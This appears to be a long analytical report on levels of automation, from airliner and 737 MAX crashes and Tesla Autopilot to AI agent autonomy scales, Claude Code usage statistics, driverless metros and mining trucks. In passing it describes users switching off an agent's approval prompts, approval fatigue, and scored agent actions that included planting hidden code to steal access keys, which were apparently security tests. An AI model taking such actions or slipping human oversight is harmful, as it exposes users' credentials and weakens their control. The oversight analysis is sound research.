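The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the autothrottle soon followed. The flight computers also switched to a mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling. A stall happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

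Little had gone wrong with the aircraft at that point. It would have kept flying if the pilots had held the nose and engine power roughly where they were, and the speed readings came back within about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it.

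The automation then made the situation harder to understand. Below 60 knots (about 110 km/h) of measured speed, the computers rejected the sensor data behind the stall warning, so the warning stopped while the stall was at its deepest. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the water less than three minutes later.

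This is close to what Bainbridge described. Two co-pilots who had been supervising a quiet cruise had to fly manually, with no warning and with contradictory instruments. The BEA found that neither had practised hand-flying at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed in similar conditions and kept control, so pilots could take over in this situation, but much less dependably than calling them a backup implies.

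The timing also matters for the single-pilot proposal. Impact came 4 minutes and 23 seconds after disconnection, but a sleeping colleague might need 35 minutes to recover fully.

### A small function on the Boeing 737 MAX

The crash of Air France 447 began when a major automatic system switched off, but the two 737 MAX crashes began when a minor one switched on. Those two crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people in all.

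The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS to compensate. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

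On both flights, the sensor MCAS was using gave false readings. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser, MCAS waited a few seconds and pushed the nose down again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and had assumed that a crew would quickly recognise the movement as a known type of fault. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who could not keep the nose up.

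The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and flew on safely after switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser. The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew about MCAS from that crash and also switched off the motor, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser back by hand.

A scale that ranks machines by how much of the task they do would put MCAS near the bottom, because it followed no route and did nothing on almost every flight. The SAE levels would exclude it altogether, as they exclude emergency braking. MCAS was dangerous because it could apply so much force on the evidence of one sensor, and because the crew did not know about it. To address these dangers, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilot.

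### Leftover tasks in cars

Canellas and Haga, who had both worked on how people interact with automation in aviation and military operations, applied the lessons of aviation to driving in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020). They argued that Level 2 is a textbook case of "leftover allocation", the practice Bainbridge had criticised.

The driver has been compared to a member of a two-person team in which only the other member has the instructions. The driver's counterpart knows only that the teammate may stop at any moment without notice, that someone must then finish the job at once, and that they will bear all the blame for any failure. A Level 2 driver is in much the same position. SAE's definition requires the driver to decide when the system is suitable and to take over immediately when it isn't, but the driver often cannot tell what the system has missed.

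Courts can hold a designer liable for foreseeable harm, and Canellas and Haga thought decades of research had made these crashes foreseeable. They argued that blaming the driver each time repeated aviation's old habit of waiting for deaths before correcting a design. They wrote that carmakers sell drivers "the fantasy of being a passenger" while treating them as fully liable.

The argument is strong against the design of the cars but weaker against the levels, which Canellas and Haga called the larger failure behind both the designs and the deaths. Under SAE's definition of Level 2, the driver must supervise, but a carmaker doesn't have to let the driver look away for a minute without a warning. A carmaker could build a strict Level 2 system or a lax one, and a regulator could insist on the strict one without changing the level. The scheme does mislead by treating "the driver supervises"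 as a complete description of a job that someone can do.

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was killed on 23 March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Tesla said he had not been paying attention despite "multiple warnings" from the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had given three warnings to put his hands on the wheel during the drive, but all of them came more than 15 minutes before the crash.

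In the last seconds before the crash, the Tesla steered left into the paved area between the motorway and an exit ramp, then accelerated to about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver did not brake or steer away. The NTSB's 2020 report attributed the crash to Autopilot steering the car into that area because of the system's limitations, and to the driver's failure to respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. It also listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The car checked for pressure on the steering wheel, which proved a poor measure of whether he was watching the road. It had detected his hands for 34 seconds of the final minute, though not in the last six.

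Later research suggests that drivers adapt to such checks. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 19,500 kilometres with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every five kilometres. Warnings that escalated because a driver was slow to respond fell by 64% between the first week and the last. The drivers had learned to respond before a warning escalated and then go back to what they were doing. The sample was small, and Tesla now also monitors drivers with a cabin camera, but the result shows why fewer escalated warnings need not mean better supervision.

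At Level 3, drivers no longer have to watch the road, but they must be ready to take over when the car asks. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023), in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, identify a smooth transfer of control as the distinctive problem of this level. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured such transfers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), with 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h). When the car asked them to resume control in an ordinary situation, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. Drivers who had been reading took longer on average, and their times varied more.

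The average response time is therefore of little use to a designer, because the system has to cope with the slowest person. The international rules for Level 3 allow for this by requiring the car to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond, normally after ten seconds. Level 3 has sold badly for other reasons, but it is more realistic on this point because it doesn't require people to watch for something that almost never happens.

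### Caution or a limit of the technology

Supporters of smaller crews can reply that the second pilot is not evidence about automation, because regulators and unions keep two people in the cockpit even though fewer could fly the aircraft.

Considerable evidence supports them. In trials that ended in 2020, an Airbus A350 taxied, took off and landed by itself. Its two pilots kept their hands hovering over the controls, according to a caption in FLYER. Flightradar24 reports that the A350 can also make an emergency descent if its pilots fail to respond, and Airbus has tested a system that would divert the aircraft to a suitable airport and land it. Airport Technology reported union opposition alongside EASA's safety findings, and unions have an interest in protecting jobs. The European study also used the existing cockpit as its reference. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of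 the systems they planned, so nobody could judge how well those would work.

Rutten and colleagues concluded only that nobody can at present demonstrate that flying with one fewer pilot is equally safe. Pilots' representatives sometimes claim more than this. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation organisation that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety, and doubted that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. However, a second pilot doesn't guarantee that mistakes will be corrected. Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls, and neither corrected the other in time.

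Automated flight has not been shown to handle the events in which a second pilot matters most. These are rare and often unlike one another, such as smoke from an unknown source or a colleague who is slowly becoming confused. A routine take-off and landing shows only that a computer can do the ordinary work, which few people doubted. Autoland responds to an emergency by landing as soon as it can, which is sensible for a small aircraft whose pilot has collapsed but would not solve every problem on an airliner over the Atlantic.

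Proving safety also takes a very large number of flights. Even if all of EHang's 5,000 flights ended without a serious accident, that would show only that the serious accident rate is no higher than about one in 1,700 flights, at the usual 95% confidence. Airliners have fewer than one fatal accident per million flights. Showing from flights alone that a new arrangement meets even that standard would take about three million flights without a fatal accident. Regulators can use simulations and engineering analysis to reduce the number of flights needed, but someone still has to supply the evidence, and manufacturers have not yet done so publicly.

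Caution and technical limits are hard to separate today as reasons for requiring two pilots. EASA plans to try the new equipment on two-pilot flights, which could help distinguish them. If the equipment detects an incapacitated pilot within about 90 seconds and catches the errors that a colleague would catch, a regulator that still insisted on two pilots would be acting on caution alone. If it fails to notice that a pilot is confused or is heading for the wrong airport, the second pilot is still doing work that no one has automated.

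## AI agent scales and how agents are used

Caution and technical limits are easier to tell apart with AI agents than with airliners. Within a day, a programmer can switch a coding agent from asking before every step to running alone without changing the agent itself, and the company behind the agent can record which setting people choose.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that people use "agent" for systems that call software tools, systems that independently pursue a goal over many steps, and systems that adapt their behaviour over time, although each kind needs different tests. The scales for agents also vary, because they do not all measure the same thing.

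### What the scales grade

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a list of five stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots that converse, reasoners that solve problems at a human level, agents that take actions, innovators that can aid in invention, and organizations that can do the work of a whole organization. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI believed it was at the first stage and approaching the second. An agent, as OpenAI used the word, could spend several days acting for a user. Unlike SAE's committee, OpenAI meant its list as a sequence, because it wanted to track its own progress. ForkLog reports that OpenAI might adjust the stages over time.

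In *Position*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed two separate scales. The first grades AI performance against that of skilled adults. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" system the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" system the 99th. To earn a grade as general AI, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. The second scale grades autonomy by AI's role in a task: none, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. Morris and colleagues argued that greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy levels but does not determine which level people should choose. They noted that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people learning to drive will still need cars that don't drive themselves.

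*Levels of AGI* uses the SAE levels as its model for discussing progress. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), still describes the performance levels as "important stages on the path toward general intelligence" and adds a list of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the SAE levels directly. At the lowest level, A.0, a system can act only as its principal (the person or people in charge of it) dictates. At A.2 it handles a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it works without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not regard A.5 as a goal, because the principal would lose control.

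A.4 resembles SAE's Level 4, which has a limited operating domain, but a domain is harder to define for an agent than for a car. An agent with a web browser and a code editor has no obvious boundary comparable to a motorway exit. The adapted levels also do not define fallback. A car can pull over, but an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it worse off than before.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It illustrates them with one agent, whose model and tools stay fixed, and one request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who does the research and calls on the agent for a summary or some code. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, who agrees a plan with the agent, divides the work with it and can take over its share at any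 time. At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks the user which topics to pursue, and the user can request changes but not make them. At Level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something like a password or a signature on something consequential. At Level 5 the user is an observer, with an activity log and an emergency off switch.

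Because the agent has the same abilities in all five versions, Feng and colleagues concluded that the developer decides its level. Their scale is already used outside universities, in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's internally built agents by risk.

| Scheme | What it grades | Meaning of the third level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stages | The kind of work that AI can do | Agents that act for a user over several days |
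| Morris and colleagues, performance | Skill compared with skilled adults | Expert, at the 90th percentile or above |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | The part AI plays in a task | Collaborator, on equal terms with a person |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Independence from the principal | Does most tasks, needs input on critical decisions |
| Feng and colleagues | The part left to the user | User advises while the agent leads |

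The scales also use the same words for different levels. An "agent" is the third of OpenAI's stages but the highest of Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels. "Consultant" ranks below "collaborator" in Morris and colleagues' scheme, where the labels describe the AI's role, but above it in Feng and colleagues', where they describe the user's. A headline that agents have "reached Level 3" could therefore mean at least five different things.

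### Capability, permission and use

These scales differ in whether they reflect what an agent can do (capability), what it may do without asking (permission) or what people actually let it do (use). None of them records use alone. OpenAI's stages and the performance levels of Morris and colleagues grade capability. Feng and colleagues' roles are closer to permission, since a developer sets them by deciding when the agent must stop for its user. Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels mix permission with use, because they expected designers and users to settle on a way of working together.

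An agent can score high on one scale and low on another. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background, doing sums that nobody checks. It can do very little, but it has more autonomy than an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice.

In practice, it is difficult to measure an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Feng and colleagues suggest assigning a level by testing an agent on a set of tasks without any help, then adding more help in each round until it passes a chosen mark. An agent that passes unaided is Level 5. But this test measures the least help an agent needs, which reflects its capability. An agent designed to consult the user but carry on if nobody replies could pass the first round and be rated Level 5, although its design belongs at Level 3.

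Engineers at ExxonMobil avoided this problem by using two scales. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each system from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do. Reviewers choose a permission level no higher than the capability level, based on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.

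They describe two systems that the company has deployed. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is rated C4 because it can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps" through several steps by itself. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential repairs, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3, but the company allows it only to give advice (A2) because wrongly sized equipment is hard to replace after a crew has installed it down a well.

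Both systems run one level below their ceiling. A company chose these two examples to illustrate its own method, so they can't show how common such gaps are, though Zheng and colleagues expected most agents to stay within A1 to A3. Their account of how permission changes is more useful to a forecaster, and it describes movement that a stage theory doesn't allow for. The company could move the data system down to A2 if conditions got worse, or up again as its means of reversing mistakes improved, without anyone having to reassess what the system can do.

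### Mathematics and freelance work

OpenAI's stages rank invention above ordinary work by agents, which allows a test of the order assumption. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each.

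Paid freelance work has proved harder for agents than that record might suggest. The Remote Labor Index, created by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and reported that it scored 41.3%, the best so far, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

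The two results come from different models and count different things, so they should be compared with care. The mathematics model made progress on about 9% of its problems, far below the 41.3% for the freelance projects. But no mathematician had solved those problems, whereas a professional had already completed each freelance project. Far more people can complete a paid freelance project than can solve an open problem in mathematics. If AI had advanced from work that is easy for people to work that is hard for them, it would have completed the freelance projects before making progress on the open problems.

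In OpenAI's defense, its stages first appeared in roughly the order listed, which is a better record than the driving levels have. ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and the company's first reasoning model in September 2024, coding agents became widely useful around the end of 2025, and the mathematics followed in 2026. The forecast is wrong only if each stage has to be complete before the next begins. But someone who heard in October that AI had reached the innovator stage, and inferred that it could handle routine commissions, would have been wrong about more than half of them.

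The fourth stage also has no threshold. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was helping scientists in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman at its one task. If "aid in invention" includes systems built for a single purpose, the fourth stage came before the first. OpenAI presumably had general systems in mind but didn't specify this in its one-line definition.

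The gap may not last. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the freelance index, the best agent scored 2.5%, and thirteen months later the top score was 41.3%. If the score keeps rising at close to that speed, OpenAI's list will seem more orderly in retrospect than it did to people using it to plan in 2026. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that general systems would probably develop unevenly, and they wanted developers to publish each model's mix of levels along with its overall grade.

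### One product at several levels

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products by Leon Staufer and colleagues, uses the five user roles to assign levels by type of product. It puts chat assistants at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which click through websites for their users, at Levels 4 to 5. It puts business platforms at Levels 1 to 2 while a customer is setting up an agent and at Levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running.

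These ranges are so wide that a business agent at "Levels 3 to 5" might consult its user throughout or never contact anyone. The index also rates browser agents at least two levels higher than the scale's inventors did. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, at Level 2 because the user could take control from it at any time. The index emphasizes how little browser agents involve people once they have started. Products changed between the two surveys, but a difference this large suggests that the rating also depends on which feature the rater considers decisive.

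Coding tools are even harder to place. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft's Copilot at Level 1, the agents from GitHub and Replit at Level 3, and Cognition's Devin at Level 4. A single tool can cover much the same range. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to reduce the number of requests. A user can confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area in which it can do little damage, or switch off all the prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. Anthropic then added an automatic mode as a safer way to skip the prompts.

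Claude Code's default mode doesn't fit any one of Feng and colleagues' levels. Approval before every action is a Level 1 control, but at Level 1 the user also does the planning, and Claude Code can plan its own steps. An agent that plans for itself and seeks approval belongs at Level 4, except that approvals at that level are supposed to be rare. With approval prompts switched off, Claude Code comes close to Level 5, but the user can still interrupt and redirect it, which Level 5 rules out. The sandbox is also hard to place on the scale because it restricts what the agent can reach, not how often it has to ask.

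Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expected that one number would not be enough to describe an agent, so they rate agents on three properties besides autonomy, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so control over a simulated world counts for less than control over a physical one. Goal complexity depends on how many subgoals the agent can balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

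| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same autonomy level, although AlphaGo could affect only a game of Go and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer. Their shared level is as uninformative as the SAE Level 4 shared by Waymo's cars and the Heathrow pods. Adding three more ratings distinguishes the two systems, but the ratings are judgements, and a developer can quickly change an agent's profile by giving it a new tool.

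### How long agents run

Records of use avoid some of these arguments because they show what people did, regardless of the system's level. The most detailed records come from Anthropic, whose *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code sessions, including a sample of about 500,000, and nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. To protect privacy, a model read and sorted the transcripts, and the researchers saw only grouped results.

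A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work to the moment it stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Both figures are correct, but they could lead a forecaster to different conclusions. One turn in a thousand reaches 45 minutes. A typical session has about four turns, so roughly one session in 250 contains a turn that long, unless long turns cluster. Turns that long may show where the most ambitious users are heading, but the ordinary user in that period got an answer within a minute of giving an instruction.

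Anthropic concluded that people were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence was a test by the evaluation group METR, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warned that this result is not directly comparable with a turn of 42 or 45 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and a model might do the same work much faster.

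The longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which is better evidence that capability alone didn't set the limit. But growing capability would also produce a gradual curve, because users don't all switch to a new model or change their habits on the day it appears. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users were evidently allowing the models more autonomy as capability grew. An overhang probably existed, but these figures don't show how large it was.

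### Approving and interrupting

New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. If each session had four turns and interruptions fell at random, about 31% of experienced users' sessions and 19% of new users' sessions would include at least one interruption.

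The users who gave the agent the most freedom also intervened the most, which does not fit the assumption that people stop being involved as autonomy rises. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong.

That doesn't make them good supervisors. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. An interruption rate also leaves out errors nobody noticed, and the laboratory work on monitoring suggests there could be many. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so part of the rise may reflect who stayed rather than what they learned.

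Requiring people to approve every step does not guarantee oversight either, because they can develop what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Tesla drivers who learned to satisfy their car's attention warnings adapted similarly. Some users are also unsure what their job is. In a study by Shome and colleagues, cited by Lassiter and Bent, participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it an instruction at all because they could not predict how far it would go.

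Claude Code also pauses its own work to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Like a Level 3 car, the agent asks for help instead of relying on a person to notice a problem. The study could not determine whether it asked at the right moments.

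### Where agents work and who decides

A model scored each action taken by agents that customers had built from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks that a computer system was still working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Some actions scored high on both, such as planting hidden code to steal access keys, but Anthropic suspected that many of these came from security tests.

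The system checks suggest that AI can be given almost full autonomy before it reaches the highest capability. People have handed over small, safe, repetitive jobs almost completely to systems much less capable than the "exceptional" general system that Morris and colleagues thought fully autonomous AI would probably need at a minimum. They did allow that this might happen for tasks that suit a system's strengths.

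A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all the actions, which is probably an overestimate because the model sometimes detected a person where there was none. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve several hundred steps one at a time. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in the sample. No other field, including customer service, sales and finance, accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting actions exaggerates software's lead, because a programming job may involve hundreds of small edits while a restaurant booking takes only a few steps. The sample also covers only one company's models. Even so, agents in early 2026 were mostly coding agents, and an autonomy level based on them would describe other occupations poorly.

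Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This time a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

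A single autonomy level can't describe that session, because the agent is an assistant in planning but nearly independent in execution. Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions from 2000 describe it better, since deciding and acting get separate ratings.

People who knew more about the subject got more work from the agent per instruction. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, and a novice's led to about five. Novices' sessions succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than a career in programming. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

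Anthropic adjusted its comparison of novices and experts for the type and estimated value of the work, though experts may still differ in other ways. It also excluded agents that run without a person in the conversation, which account for a substantial share of activity and are the most likely to have high autonomy. In the sessions the study covered, the person's contribution shifted from writing code to knowing what the code should do.

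### Success rates in AI research

AI laboratories have few reasons to restrict their own agents, so their internal results are a better guide to the limits of what agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how coding agents contribute to the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) and 25% when writing the code that serves finished models to users.

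These agents were all used at one company in the same period, so caution or regulation is unlikely to explain the gap. Bainbridge described people monitoring machines that did the work, but at OpenAI the roles are largely reversed. The agents are most dependable at monitoring, while engineers still have to write or fix most of the serving code.

Longer tasks were also harder for agents, but the completion rate on them rose proportionally faster. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, a 2.7-fold increase compared with a doubling for the shorter tasks. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, which could bias the figures in either direction. They may avoid tasks they expect agents to fail, or try harder ones as agents improve.

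Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI concluded people are "still central to AI development". The Rundown AI noted that, in earlier company figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in, and that the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning remained a small part of what the agents did. People decided what to do and gave several agents limited parts of the work, much as Claude Code users did.

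### The sequence in coding

Programming is the strongest example for the view that autonomy arrives in order. Tools first completed the line a programmer was typing, then answered questions in a chat window, then carried out whole tasks as agents, and finally worked in teams. GitHub's Copilot reached the first three steps in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Anthropic observed in February 2026 that many of the most sophisticated agents of the year before had worked in a single conversation, while systems of several agents now ran for hours.

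Agents became dependable quite suddenly. In February 2026 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted the remark that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", which he filed under a November 2025 turning point. That is one programmer's impression, but usage records are also consistent with improvement. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while running software, analysing data and writing documents all grew.

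The steps were also connected, as a theory of stages requires. The same companies built several of them, often on the same models, and users who had experience with approvals later stopped using them. This gives some support, from a different industry, to Zheng Yali's argument that Level 3 cars would accustom drivers to giving up control. A forecast in 2022 of chat, then agents, then teams would have been correct.

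On a finer scale, the order in which agents were released matches their autonomy levels less closely. Feng and colleagues put Devin, which Cognition announced in 2024, at Level 4, above the GitHub and Replit agents of 2025 at Level 3. Voyager, one of their Level 5 examples, dates from 2023. It played the video game Minecraft, where a mistake harms nobody, so its developers could remove the user early. Waymo could remove the driver for much the same reason, since it had also kept the operating domain small.

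The later steps did not displace the earlier ones. Testing code and directing other agents made up only 5% of the sessions in the June study, although counting agents that run without a conversation would raise that share. Most turns were still short, and Claude Code still asked for approval unless the user told it not to. Individual users also did not have to follow the same sequence as the industry. About one in five sessions by newcomers already ran with every approval switched off.

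## Why sectors automate at different speeds

The automation histories of six kinds of machine differ by decades, but many fields now use level schemes similar to the one for cars. Eliot (2020), in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, called the SAE levels a "gold standard" and used them as the model for seven levels of legal reasoning. He also cited six levels for medical robots and seven for virtual assistants. Such similar numbering can easily lead a planner to suppose that a Level 3 surgical robot and a Level 3 car have progressed equally far, and that one field will automate about as fast as another.

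### Metro trains

Railways use Grades of Automation, numbered 0 to 4. At Grade 0 a person drives by sight, as tram drivers do in street traffic. At Grade 1 the driver still drives, but the system stops the train if it passes a red signal or goes too fast. At Grade 2 the train drives itself between stations, and a driver in the cab deals with the doors and any problems. At Grade 3 the train has an attendant but no driver. *Automated metros*, a web page by the international public transport association UITP, defines Grade 4 as fully automatic running "without any operating staff onboard".

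The first Grade 4 metro opened in 1981. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had 2,279 km of such lines, or 11% of the world's metro length, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Progress has been slow even though metros run on their own track, usually with no other traffic.

Much of the delay comes from the age of the networks. A city that converts an old line has to replace the signalling, replace or rebuild the trains, and put barriers or sensors at every platform while passengers are still using the line. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reports UITP's view that the investment can pay for itself within a decade if the old equipment was due for replacement anyway. A city that renewed its trains last year therefore has good reason to wait thirty years to automate.

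Paris converted its Line 4 straight from Grade 2 to Grade 4. The work began in 2016, and trains with and without drivers shared the track from September 2022 until December 2023. In RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by the international arm of the Paris operator, the engineering consultant Eric Peissel recommends Grade 3 for some old lines because it avoids the high cost of platform doors. Grade 3 can therefore be a cheaper alternative to Grade 4, but a city that can afford the doors may not need it.

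RATP Dev also describes driverless running as increasingly the normal choice for new lines. UITP's figures suggest that it is becoming more common but is not yet the norm. The world's metros grew by about 3,160 km between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, and Grade 4 lines grew by roughly 950 km, including conversions. That is about 30% of the growth, up from 10% in the previous three years.

Metro automation has been hard to forecast, even though the industry plans its lines years ahead. UITP forecast 2,200 km of automated lines by 2025, and the total reached that two years early. UITP's next forecast, in its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), started from 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and projected that the total would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to plan. The total slightly more than doubled, falling about 800 km short.

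### Haul trucks in mines

Driverless haul trucks, which carry rock and ore out of open pits, entered commercial service in Chile in 2008, 27 years after the first Grade 4 metro. They are now spreading faster than metros ever did. Mining Technology, a trade publication, reports that the number in operation rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 in July 2025.

Most of that growth happened in China, where the number of trucks rose from 562 to 2,090. In the rest of the world, it rose only 15%, from 1,518 to 1,742. The trucks do the same job at the same autonomy level in both places, so the speed of automation varies even within a single sector.

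Mining Technology expected close to 5,000 driverless trucks by the end of 2030, but growth would have to slow suddenly for the total to be that low. Reports from 2026 make that forecast look far too low. Skillings, a mining magazine, writes that Komatsu has commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck in the largest size class, and that the Chinese company EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 trucks. Charles Pitts, writing about EACON's competitor CiDi, warns that such company figures are shipments to date, not an audited count of trucks at work.

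A mine owner controls the roads, decides who may use them and can fit a transmitter to every vehicle. The savings are also large. Haul trucks typically account for 40% to 60% of an open-pit mine's operating costs, according to CCE Online News, and a driverless truck doesn't stop for shift breaks. CiDi reports about one remote supervisor for every 100 trucks at some sites. Pitts cautions that the ratio depends on the mine's layout, the traffic and how often something unusual happens.

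### Freight trucks and tractors

A driverless motorway truck is also Level 4, but it shares the road with other traffic. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with an empty cab in spring 2025. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although no regulator had required an observer and the company said its system did not need one.

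PlusAI, another developer, is still aiming for a commercial launch in 2027. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports company figures showing that 85.2% of trips in the first half of 2026 needed no remote assistance. Roughly one trip in seven needed help, on routes the company had chosen.

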